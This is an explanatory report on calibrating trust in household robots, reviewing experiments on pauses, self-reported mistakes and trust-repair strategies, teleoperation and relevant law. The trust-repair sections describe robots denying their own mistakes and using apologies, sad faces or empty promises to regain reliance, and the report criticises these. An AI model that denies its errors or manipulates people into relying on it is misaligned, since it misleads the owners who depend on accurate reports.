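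A robot's pauses help its owner only if they are more common before failures than before successes. Suppose a robot succeeds with 80% of wine glasses, and pauses before 60% of its failures and 20% of its successes. Its chance of success is then 57% when it pauses and 89% when it doesn't. The break-even rate for the glass is 75%, so the owner should take the glass when the robot pauses and otherwise let the robot continue. If the robot paused equally often before failures and successes, its chance of success would be 80% whether or not it paused, and she would learn nothing from a pause. Developers could check how often pauses precede failures and successes in recordings of trials they have already run. They should probably do so before training the robot to move more smoothly, because that could remove a useful warning.

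In *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs* (Esterwood, Ali and colleagues, 2023), 20 people monitored two simulated self-driving ground vehicles while playing a game for bonus money. Six times, a vehicle met an obstacle and asked the person to steer around it. Each vehicle also stopped once for no reason without asking for help. It then told half of the participants, "I promise I'll ask for help when I need it next time", and said nothing to the others.

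People who heard the promise rated the vehicles as significantly more benevolent, meaning more concerned with the person's interests, but no more capable. The difference in overall trustworthiness could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Neither vehicle failed again after its promise, so participants never found out whether it would keep that promise.

The researchers report only questionnaire ratings, but a promise to ask for help matters mainly because it affects where people direct their attention. Someone who believes the promise can stop watching the vehicles and concentrate on the game. That is sensible if the vehicles ask for help before nearly every failure, but if they ask before only half of them, she will miss the other half.

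### First sessions with a new robot

The work on critical moments by Huang and colleagues comes closest to testing the first sessions that Pagliarani and colleagues suggest. Huang and colleagues also propose a simple rule for supervising a program afterwards. Under this rule, the person should step in only when the moment matters and the program has not shown that it can act correctly.

In the Pong experiment, people who had seen the program make the right choices tended to take over less often at critical moments than people who knew only that it won 95% of its games. In the driving simulation, seeing critical moments helped people distinguish a better policy from a worse one. These two results are the best support for introductory sessions. But the rule requires an owner to notice what the session left out, and the Pong players responded only weakly when critical moments were missing.

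A first session without failures may lead people to trust a robot too much. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal had 54 people each solve six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot made no mistakes in the first puzzle. People then rated their trust in it at 6.66 out of 7 on average, although the researchers had told them it might make minor errors. It then failed in three of the next five puzzles. The rating doesn't show how miscalibrated their trust was, but they had clearly not learned to expect failures. A demonstration at home should probably include at least one chore that the robot often gets wrong.

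### A robot that notices its own mistakes

In each puzzle, the person and the robot took turns placing seven flat shapes on a printed outline. The robot failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. With 18 people it failed in the same way every time, and with the other 36 it failed in three different ways.

Everyone also saw three reactions, one after each failure, in varying order. When the robot was unaware of its mistake, it carried on in silence. When it was partly aware, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix any problems. When it was fully aware, it named the mistake and apologised, then corrected any piece it had misplaced or failed to pick up.

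| Failure | What the robot did | Effect of awareness on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Held a piece still for 15 seconds | None detected |
| Wrong place | Put a small triangle where the parallelogram belonged | Higher trust, whether partly or fully aware |
| Failed grasp | Didn't close its gripper, then moved as if it held the piece | Higher trust, whether partly or fully aware |

Tabatabaei and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between partial and full awareness, so admitting that something might be wrong seems to bring most of the benefit. A robot that freezes may not need to comment on it, because people don't always see a freeze as a failure. One participant called it "processing time", although another found the wait awkward.

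They also conclude that repeated failures of one type did less damage than varied ones, but the difference in trust was not significant (p = 0.36). The only significant difference was in how intelligent the robot seemed after the second failure, and it had disappeared by the third. With just 18 people in the group that saw one type of failure, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in trust. People trusted the robot less after a failure that followed a mild one than after a failure that followed a severe one. Tabatabaei and colleagues believe that a severe failure after a mild one does the most damage, but their test of that combination was not significant (p = 0.19).

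For calibration, average trust matters less here than whether people could predict the next failure. Someone who has watched the robot fumble its grasp twice could move closer when it reaches for a third piece. They would have less idea what to watch for if the robot had instead frozen once and misplaced a triangle once. The experiment can't show whether repeating the same failure improved people's supervision, because the researchers didn't ask participants to predict failures and told them not to touch anything during the robot's turn.

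The extra trust in an aware robot is at least partly deserved. Suppose an owner gains 1 point when the robot puts a dish in the right cupboard. If it puts the dish in the wrong one, she loses 3 points if nobody notices, but only 1 if the robot tells her. If it reports 80% of its mistakes, her average loss per mistake falls from 3 points to 1.4, and the success rate at which using the robot breaks even falls from 75% to 58%. She can reasonably rely on it more, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. This wouldn't apply if the robot broke a wine glass, because telling her about it wouldn't reduce the loss.

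A robot's silence can also hide a failure from the person who needs to correct it. One participant said of a misplaced piece that "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". People gave the silent robot lower trust ratings on average, but this participant deferred to it when it was wrong.

People reacted differently to the robot's requests for help. Some were glad to know what to do, but one was troubled because the robot seemed "incapable of amending this problem without help". That impression was accurate, given what the robot had just shown, but a designer who wanted only to raise trust would try to remove it.

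The experiment scripted the robot's awareness, so the robot never missed a failure it was supposed to notice or reported one that hadn't happened. A household robot would depend on an imperfect failure detector, and an owner used to hearing about mistakes might take the robot's silence as proof that a task had succeeded. Full awareness also combined an explanation, an apology and usually a repair, so the results don't show which of them people valued.

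### Three wrong boxes

Apologising is one kind of trust repair, which means anything a robot says or does to win back trust after a failure. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) compared four kinds by having a robot co-worker make repeated mistakes. The task, described in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023), is set in a simulated warehouse, where the robot picks up boxes and the person checks each serial number against a display. The team has to process ten boxes, gaining a point for each correct one and losing a point for each incorrect one it lets through. The robot fails by presenting the wrong box, which wastes time.

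After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained what had happened or promised to do better. Esterwood links each strategy to a different way of changing someone's mind. Apologies are meant to make people forgive the robot and promises to make them forget the mistake, while explanations inform people and denials misinform them.

*Robot* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023) describes an experiment with 240 participants in which no strategy for repairing trust fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief in the robot's benevolence, but not in its ability or integrity. Denials worked worst. Participants rated trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show whether a repair worked after the first mistake and wore off by the third.

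This result is mostly good for calibration, although Esterwood and Robert present it as a limit on trust repair. A robot that has picked the wrong box three times in a short job is less able than it first seemed, and people were right not to let an apology persuade them otherwise. Explanations worked about as well as apologies and promises, which suggests that people learned little from the explanations. An explanation would be more useful if it helped people predict the next mistake, for example by saying that the robot confuses 8 with 3.

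Explanations have worked better in other experiments. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simulated military task, explaining an error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness that people rated. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a later analysis in which Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the average effect of trust repair, though statistically significant, was "so small that it's not practically meaningful", in Esterwood's words.

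### Broken promises and sad faces

In the online study *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) showed people a robot whose speech repeatedly failed to match its gestures. When the robot promised to improve and then failed again, people trusted it significantly less than when it had made a general apology. A follow-up, *Broken Trust*, replaced the robot with a human actor, and mismatched speech and gestures reduced people's trust in the actor too.

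People with calibrated trust should lose more trust in a robot that fails again after promising to do better than in one that fails again after only apologizing. Unlike an apology, a promise is a claim about the next attempt, so breaking it shows that the robot's statements about itself are unreliable. A household robot can't honestly promise to do better unless something has changed, such as its software or the way it will attempt the task. If the robot will use the same model to try the same grasp tomorrow, its owner should expect the same success rate.

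Other researchers have added facial expressions. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two construction tasks. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task, and went to a storage area to count the remaining bricks in the other. After a success, it showed a glad expression and gave a brief confirmation. After a failure, it showed a sad one, apologised and asked for a second chance.

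Trust rose after the robot succeeded and dropped sharply after it failed. The robot's apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in people's answers to questions about interaction and communication. Their view of the robot's competence recovered only partly, which is reasonable given that the robot had only apologised.

Naderi and colleagues also asked whether people would give the robot the job again, which is a closer measure of reliance than a rating. 90% were willing after one failure and 63% after two. The drop is sensible, but everyone saw the robot's sad face and heard its apology, so it is unclear how many would have given it another chance without them.

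Trust in a robot can recover even if the robot does not improve. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) describes a robot that helped people bathe and began making deliberate errors partway through. Ratings of its reliability and competence fell when the errors started, then returned almost to their original level while the errors continued. The errors may have seemed minor, but if the robot had apologized partway through them, an experimenter could easily have credited the apology with the recovery.

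### When winning back trust is the wrong goal

Nearly all these studies count recovered trust as a success, but it benefits the owner only if the robot performs well enough afterwards. Suppose a robot breaks a wine glass and its owner's estimate of its success rate falls to 65%, which is below the break-even rate, so she starts carrying the glasses herself. The robot then apologises, which raises her estimate to 80%, and she lets it carry them again. If its true success rate is 95%, the apology gains her an average of 2.4 points per glass. If the true rate is 60%, it loses her an average of 1.8 points per glass. The apology is the same in both cases, so she can't use it to tell how reliable her robot is.

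*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) likewise argues that explanations should bring trust into line with what the system can do instead of simply increasing it. Esterwood partly agrees. He advises that a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair anyone's trust, but he also warns that a robot that has learned from its mistake may never get the chance to prove it. That is a fair defence of trust repair, because an owner who has taken back the glasses won't see the robot improve. It justifies asking her for a supervised second attempt with a plastic cup, which would give her new evidence, but not using a sad face to persuade her to leave the room.

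Measuring behaviour instead of attitudes doesn't settle whether people's trust is well calibrated. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a simulated evacuation in which the timing of a robot's message to repair trust changed how many people followed it after an error. More followers would be an improvement only if the robot could now lead them to the exit. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) studied 82 people in a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise and then either apologised or denied it. They recorded whether people retaliated, which may reveal resentment but not whether someone would rely on the robot for a chore.

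A robot can also gain trust through its manner before anything goes wrong. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a small talking robot. One version gave only basic help, while the other offered guidance unprompted and responded to signs of frustration with encouragement. When the robot could understand people well enough to hold a conversation, the responsive version earned significantly more trust, but puzzle accuracy did not reliably differ between the two versions. This was a pilot study without full random assignment, so the higher trust may have had other causes.

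People can have good reason to trust a robot more over time even if the robot hasn't changed. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's trust in a robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed constant. They also cite professional dancers who came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate it. A trust questionnaire can't show whether people have learned when to be careful, as the dancers had, or have merely got used to the errors.

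### Has anyone lowered excessive trust?

*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes that a robot decide whether to dampen or repair a person's trust by comparing its probability of success with the person's estimate of that probability. The robot would need to know both numbers, and robot foundation models are poor at estimating their own probability of success.

Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, tried raising, dampening, damaging and repairing trust in a single session. Volunteers played a guessing game with a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall, and they could win a chocolate or lose it by guessing wrongly. The robot first demonstrated its skill and talked about objects in the room. It then described its limitations, next was mean or played against the volunteer, and finally apologised and behaved well.

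Technical problems left usable data from only 14 of the 24 volunteers. Trust fell significantly after the bad behaviour and rose significantly after the apology, but the researchers report no test of whether the robot's description of its limitations had lowered trust. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, and the apology came with good behaviour, so the apology may not have contributed to the rise. The bad behaviour mainly reduced people's trust in the robot's morals. Their trust in its performance did not fall significantly (p = 0.07), which is appropriate because a robot's meanness doesn't affect how well it performs pantomime.

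Better evidence supports giving people accurate information before an action to reduce excessive reliance. For example, precise descriptions helped people reject an AI model's wrong moves. None of the repair experiments described here varied both the repair and the robot's later reliability. *Investigating the Effects of (Empty) Promises on Human-Automation Interaction and Trust Repair* (Albayram, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) examined the related problem of empty promises.

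A suitable experiment on apologies would have four groups. After a failure, the robot would apologise to two groups and say nothing to the other two. It would then succeed 95% of the time with one group that heard an apology and one that didn't, and 60% of the time with the remaining two. Before each attempt, participants would decide whether to let the robot act, with points at stake. An apology would improve calibration if it widened the gap between how often people relied on the more reliable robot and how often they relied on the less reliable one.

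### Which behaviours have the best evidence?

The table ranks the behaviours by how well these experiments support using them to calibrate trust. The order near the middle is a matter of judgement because the evidence there is indirect.

| Behaviour | Evidence for calibration | Evidence for trust, liking or comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Showing critical moments in a first session | Moderate. People distinguished a better policy from a worse one, but only in hypothetical take-overs (Huang and colleagues) | Weak |
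| Reporting or correcting its own mistake | Indirect. People learn of failures they could miss, but nobody measured reliance (Tabatabaei and colleagues) | Good for noticeable mistakes |
| Asking for help | Indirect. It tells people when to step in, if the robot asks at the right times | Mixed. Some welcome it and others see incompetence |
| Moving legibly | A plausible argument (Pagliarani and colleagues) | Not measured in that work |
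| Hesitating | Unclear, because a pause has many possible causes | Mixed |
| Explaining a mistake | None here, though an explanation that predicts the next failure should help | Small average benefit |
| Apologising | None. Harmful if it restores reliance on a robot that will fail again | Small average benefit |
| Promising to improve | None. Harmful if people believe an empty promise | Raises perceived benevolence, but a broken promise lowers trust |
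| Denying a mistake | None. It gives people false information | Worst of the verbal repairs |

Correcting a mistake and compensating the person for it would rank near the top for comfort and liking, and denial would rank at the bottom. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which compensation was the most effective repair after moral violations, raising trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

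Compensation can also change how much an owner should rely on the robot. If the manufacturer replaces every wine glass the robot breaks, and this cuts the owner's loss from 9 points to 3, the break-even success rate falls from 75% to 50%. It would then make sense for her to let a robot with a 60% success rate carry the glasses, even though the robot has not improved.

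## Supervising a household robot: owners, remote operators and the law

If a household robot does 20 jobs a day and succeeds at 98% of them, it fails on average once every two and a half days. A robot that succeeds at 99.9% of the same jobs fails once every 50 days. The second robot does far less damage but is harder to supervise, because its owner would have to watch about 1,000 jobs to see one failure.

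| Success rate | Average time between failures | Chance of a first week without a failure | Watching time per failure, if each job takes ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Half a day | Almost none | 1.7 hours |
| 98% | 2.5 days | 6% | 8 hours |
| 99% | 5 days | 24% | 17 hours |
| 99.9% | 50 days | 87% | 167 hours |

Not watching is often the right choice. Suppose the owner would catch a share *d* of the failures in time to prevent the loss. Watching then saves her an average of

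(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*

per job. In the table-clearing experiment, a broken wine glass cost 9 points and a successful delivery gained 3. If the owner caught every failure, watching a robot with a 98% success rate would save her 0.18 points per glass, or 6% of what the help is worth. With a 99.9% success rate it would save 0.3%, so she might as well go and read.

Now suppose the robot's job is to turn off the stove, and a failure loses 3,000 points. Watching the 99.9% robot would save an average of 3 points each time, which is all its help is worth, so she would do just as well to turn off the stove herself. Watching a very reliable robot is justified only when its rare failures would be terrible, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

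### Why attention lapses as failures become rare

Psychologists have studied lapses in vigilance since the Second World War, when radar operators missed faint signals late in their shifts. In Mackworth's (1948) *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour.

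People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Failures are about that rare for a robot with a 99% success rate. Some will be easier to notice than a picture of a tool because they make a noise, as when the robot drops a pan, but the person supervising will hear them too late to prevent them.

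Automation complacency, a separate problem, means checking a machine too little because it usually works, typically while doing something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault. People caught far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They did well when watching the gauges was their only task.

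That last result is discouraging for homes, because people buy a robot so that they can do something else. Experience may not help much. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the evidence, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not overcome it.

### What people do when a robot becomes dangerous

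An owner who notices a robot's failure still has to respond to it. Morales, Carter and colleagues studied how people react when a robot damages property or seems about to hurt them in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (2019). Each of 64 people stood across a table from Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot larger than most adults, while it packed 11 grocery items. The robot failed with three of the items.

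In one failure, which threatened the person, the robot either threw a foam potato past their left shoulder or waved a cereal box close to them. In another, which damaged property, it either crushed a bag of crisps or pushed the whole shopping bag off the table. In the third, which was harmless, it twice failed to grip a cereal box and could pack it only if the person moved the box into its gripper.

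Of the 32 participants who met the harmless failure first, 26 helped. Of the other 32, who had already seen the robot threaten them and damage the shopping, 19 helped. The researchers' one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.0497. A two-sided test would give about 0.10, so the evidence that the earlier failures discouraged people from helping is weak.

The experiment tested whether people will help a stuck robot, so it doesn't show whether they will stop a dangerous one. When the robot threatened them, 53 of the 64 participants visibly moved away. This is sensible, but it leaves the robot running. An owner who backs away from a swinging arm needs a way to stop the robot from across the room, perhaps by voice if she is holding a baby.

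Morales and colleagues were more worried that nearly 60% of those who had seen the robot behave dangerously later reached into its workspace to help with the cereal. The setting may have reassured these people, since 31 of the 64 participants did not believe the failures were accidental and one mentioned the safety rules for university research. A robot that gets stuck after a violent movement should probably tell people to keep back until it has shut down its arms.

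In tests with a slower robot arm, people became distracted and comfortable, so failures usually caught them by surprise. Slow movement gives an owner more time to step in, but it may also make the owner less likely to be watching.

### What the robots on sale do by themselves

Few owners face these problems yet. The Gadgeteer's *Home Robots in 2026* (2026) found in May that almost none of the home robots shown at January's CES trade fair had reached homes. The best-known robot on sale is NEO, a 30-kilogram humanoid from 1X. In its launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X offered it for $20,000 or $499 a month and promised the first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States.

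Those deliveries had probably not begun by early November. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November and noted the chief executive's promise to get it into homes that year. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, mentions "initial consumer deployments". These may be trials, because The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* describes a home-testing programme that precedes customer deliveries.

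According to the launch announcement, NEO can open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For any chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot remotely. This is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance for all of a task or only the hard parts. The announcement also promises laundry folding and tidying "with the click of a button" but gives no success rate for any job, so a buyer can't tell from it which chores the robot will do alone.

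Demonstrations suggest that early owners will often need remote operators. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) recounts a day that a Wall Street Journal reporter spent with NEO. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot throughout as it loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from the fridge. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged in July that NEO had impressive hands but still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

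During a remote-control session, the operator sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, 1X has promised that owners can choose the hours when operators may take control, have people's faces blurred, and mark rooms that the robot must not enter under remote control. A ring of light on the robot's head shows when a session is active.

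It is less clear what buyers can refuse. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that early customers must accept that employees will see into their homes. Yet the company, in published answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, says that owners who don't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out". Both statements can be true if the opt-out covers training data but not live video, so buyers need to know which the opt-out covers.

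The contracts from the launch give buyers little information or protection. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), performance data on the company's website are only a "general illustration", not a warranty, and the company limits its liability to the deposit. Buyers see the full terms of sale only when they complete the purchase. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which buyers accept when they pre-order, covers website visits, payments and job applications but doesn't mention the robot's cameras or remote operators.

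A simpler robot, Weave's Isaac 0, reached homes earlier. *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) reported in February that the company was delivering the stationary laundry-folding machine to customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. It takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load. When it gets stuck, a remote worker corrects it, which typically takes 5 to 10 seconds.

| | NEO (1X) | Isaac 0 (Weave) | Isaac 1 (Weave) |
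|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Customer deliveries promised by the end of 2026 | In Bay Area homes since early 2026 | Open for pre-order |
| What it does alone | Opens doors, fetches things, turns off lights | Folds T-shirts, long-sleeved tops and shorts | Some of its laundry, bed-making and tidying |
| When staff take over | At scheduled times, for chores it doesn't know | Briefly, when it gets stuck, as with trousers or pillowcases | For some tasks |
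| What staff receive | Video and sound | Limited camera and diagnostic feeds, without sound | Not specified in launch coverage |

Trend Hunter's *Teleoperated Laundry Folding Robots* describes what Isaac 0 folds and what its remote workers receive. TechRadar describes the mobile Isaac 1's chores, and T3's *Forget the LG CLOiD* adds that it has physical signals to show when it is working.

Weave updates Isaac 0's software every week. An owner who does one load a day therefore sees each version do only about seven loads. Even if all seven come out well, the true success rate could be as low as 59%. She can't learn from her own laundry how reliable the current version is, so she depends on the company to tell her.

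### How hidden operators would mislead an owner

Remote help also makes a robot look more capable than it is. Suppose a robot working alone delivers 70% of wine glasses safely, and a remote worker rescues nine out of every ten attempts that would have failed. The owner sees 97% of the glasses arrive safely. She would be right to rely on the robot while the worker is there, since each delivery gains her an average of 2.6 points. If the internet connection drops, or the company cuts its night shift, relying on the robot loses her an average of 0.6 points per glass, even though the robot looks no different to her.

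An owner's trust in a household robot can still be well placed when remote operators help control it. She is relying on the robot and its operators together, so she needs to know how well they perform together and what happens when the operators are away. Hidden help would also mislead her about which new jobs the robot can do on its own. If an operator guided the robot while it carried wine glasses, their safe arrival is no evidence that the robot's model can handle a vase.

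Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when they believe a robot works alone, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*. They invited 33 people to the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House to look after a friend's cat with the help of Pepper, a humanoid robot. A hidden operator controlled Pepper in every session. The researchers told 16 people that the robot was autonomous. They told the other 17 about the operator, showed them the control room and had the operator come in before each task to adjust the robot.

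| What people did | Told it was autonomous | Told it was remotely controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the robot their ID | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Filled the cat's bowl | 13 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| Asked it for help with a Sudoku | 10 of 16 | 13 of 17 |
| Danced with it | 7 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

None of these differences was significant, but with groups this small, even a real 30-point difference would usually not be significant. People who believed the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere (6.36 compared with 5.16). Sincerity was the only one of four aspects of trust that differed significantly, and that difference would not be significant after correcting for the four tests.

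The experiment doesn't settle how undisclosed teleoperation affects reliance. Fallahi and colleagues kept the robot's behaviour the same, which isolated the effect of the label. The greater danger at home is that an owner will mistake the operator's skill for the robot's. To study that, researchers would have to ask people what they think the robot could do without the operator.

1X has disclosed its use of remote operators, and owners are unlikely to miss NEO's sessions because they are scheduled. The corrections to Weave's Isaac 0 are easier to overlook because they are brief and unscheduled. New Atlas complains that although Weave mentions remote help, much of its messaging reads as if the robot were fully autonomous. An opinion article in The Robot Report argues that 1X must be open about when a person is in control. A light on the robot can show this, but only to people in the room.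 The app could also keep a record, such as "31 loads folded alone, nine with help", which would show the owner whether better results come from the robot or from more help by staff.

### What the law requires

European law comes closest to regulating calibrated trust directly, but its most relevant duties may not apply to home robots. The EU AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to come with instructions stating their accuracy and known limits, and to have a stop button or a similar way for people to interrupt them. Article 14 also requires makers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of the system.

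Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard in a home. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, so awareness alone is unlikely to. The article also emphasises systems that give information or recommendations, whereas a household robot acts. The Act requires organisations to assign oversight to competent, trained people, but it exempts anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A family therefore has no such duty, and nobody else has to supervise the robot for them.

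A household robot might not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. For AI in products, the category generally depends on whether other EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires this for certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, such as a learned detector that stops an arm when a child comes near. A robot that folds towels with a foundation model but uses simple conventional software to stop on contact could fall outside the category.

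The Machinery Regulation itself would protect an owner better. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through design, then through protective measures, and only then through warnings to users. Where relevant, machines that learn and act with some autonomy must also communicate what they are going to do and why in terms the operator can understand. But the regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is debatable whether a humanoid robot with Wi-Fi that does the laundry counts as a household appliance.

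| Rule | Does it apply to home robots? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: oversight, accuracy and instructions | Only if the robot is high-risk | August 2027 in the original text; the European Commission proposed August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: telling people they are dealing with AI | Yes, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, unless the robot counts as an excluded household appliance | 20 January 2027 |
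| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, including defects that a maker's software updates cause | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots | It covers mobile servant robots, but is voluntary | 2014 edition; a revision has been in preparation |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Yes. Makers must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard | In force |
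| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes. It bans deceptive claims | In force |

The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties in November 2025, and lawmakers negotiating the change also discussed regulating AI in machinery only under the machinery rules. Whichever start date applies, someone who buys a robot in late 2026 can't yet count on the high-risk duties.

The AI Act's disclosure rule requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but not to tell them when a person is operating it remotely. In Europe, data protection law fills much of this gap, because a company that collects video of identifiable people has to tell them why it collects the video and who receives it. That duty extends to visitors, who never agreed to the owner's contract.

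ISO 13482 treats wrong autonomous decisions as a separate hazard, alongside collisions and electric shocks, and describes ways to limit a robot's speed and force. A manufacturer can follow the standard without measuring what owners believe about the robot.

The United States has no federal law that sets human-oversight duties specifically for home robots. A company that sold a remotely controlled robot as autonomous could still face legal action for deception. In a similar case involving software, prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate in April 2025 with defrauding investors by claiming that AI completed purchases that human workers made by hand. Some states, including California, also require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, which could affect the use of a robot with microphones when guests visit.

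None of these rules sets a minimum success rate for a chore or requires manufacturers to retest every chore after an update. The new liability directive gives them a financial reason to do so, but it applies only after someone has suffered damage.

### Asking the owner first

To reduce the burden of watching, a robot could work unsupervised but ask permission before doing anything irreversible, such as throwing away papers or pouring bleach. Guests in the Hertfordshire experiment obeyed odd requests more readily when they could undo the result, which suggests that people do consider whether an action can be undone.

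The drawback is approval fatigue, where people say yes out of habit because they have answered so many requests. Suppose three of the robot's 20 daily jobs need the owner's permission, and it would get 99% of them right. She would answer about 90 requests a month and should refuse about one, which is as rare as the rarest tools in the search experiment. The robot also has to wait if she is asleep or out, and a maker could later use her approval to blame her for any damage.

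How the robot asks for permission would matter. "May I tidy the desk?" gives the person being asked nothing to check, whereas a photograph of the letter that the robot is about to shred lets them spot a mistake. But asking for permission can't prevent a clumsy grip, and neither can asking which bowl to use.

### Having remote staff check

Remote staff can concentrate on the moments when something seems wrong. If a robot in each of 1,000 homes does 20 jobs a day and succeeds 99% of the time, the failure detector from the earlier example would send the staff 2,160 alarms a day, with 11 false alarms for every real one. At a minute each, checking them would take 36 hours, or between four and five full-time shifts. The staff should find it easier to stay alert than an owner who watches everything, because one alarm in 12 is real, while she sees only one failure in 100 jobs.

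But they would also look into homes 1,980 times a day when nothing was wrong. A stranger would watch each household through the camera about twice a day, and blurring faces does not hide a letter on the table or a bottle of medicine. *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* (Guo, 2022) reports that test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner photographed people at home, and that contract workers who labelled the pictures shared some of them online. The people in the test had agreed to data collection, but hardly to having their pictures shared online.

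Remote staff also react too slowly to save a falling glass, and they can't help at all without a connection. They are better suited to helping a robot that gets stuck or makes a mess, when a minute's delay matters little. A remote operator's account controls a pair of arms inside a home, so someone who stole the password could do physical harm.

### Limits that hold whatever the owner believes

A manufacturer can also limit what the robot can do. Children and visitors benefit from these limits even if they know nothing about the robot's success rate. Speed limits are especially effective because kinetic energy increases with the square of speed. A 30-kilogram robot has 15 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and less than 4 at half that speed.

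Speed limits do little to reduce the danger from what the robot is holding, though. 1X says NEO can carry 25 kilograms. If NEO dropped that load from 75 centimetres, it would hit the floor, or somebody's foot, with about 184 joules of energy. Soft padding on the robot wouldn't help, and could even lead parents to trust the robot too much near a toddler. The robot therefore also needs limits on how much it may carry and what it may handle.

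Børnich has said that NEO won't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, as Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports. If the company relies on a foundation model that has learned to refuse hot pans, the model may fail to recognise one or change its behaviour after an update. A heat sensor that opens the gripper would be worse, because the robot would drop the pan. A safe limit therefore has to stop the robot before it lifts. Separate software should apply the same limits when a remote operator is in control.

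A robot that is not allowed to touch the stove leaves it to the owner, even on the many days when the robot would have managed well. In effect, the maker chooses to undertrust the robot on everyone's behalf. This is reasonable for the stove, because nobody can yet show that a robot exceeds a break-even rate of 99.9%. A ban on handling wine glasses would be excessive, since the owner can judge what a glass is worth.

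| Arrangement | What it handles well | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner watches | Visible failures, while she pays attention | Rare or sudden failures | Her time |
| Owner approves irreversible acts | Wrong choices she can recognise | Clumsy handling after she has agreed | Interruptions and habitual approval |
| Remote staff review alarms | Stuck robots and slow failures | Sudden failures, lost connections | Privacy and wages |
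| Limits on force, speed and access | Severe harm of foreseeable kinds | Mistakes within the limits | Slower work and fewer chores |

A household could combine these approaches. Suppose 16 of the robot's 20 daily jobs involve towels, toys and other things that can't do much damage. The robot could do these unwatched within its limits, and call remote staff only if it got stuck and the owner had agreed to let them look. It could ask before the three jobs that involve throwing things away or carrying something valuable, and leave the stove to the owner. The owner would then answer three questions a day and turn off the stove, instead of watching the robot for 200 minutes.
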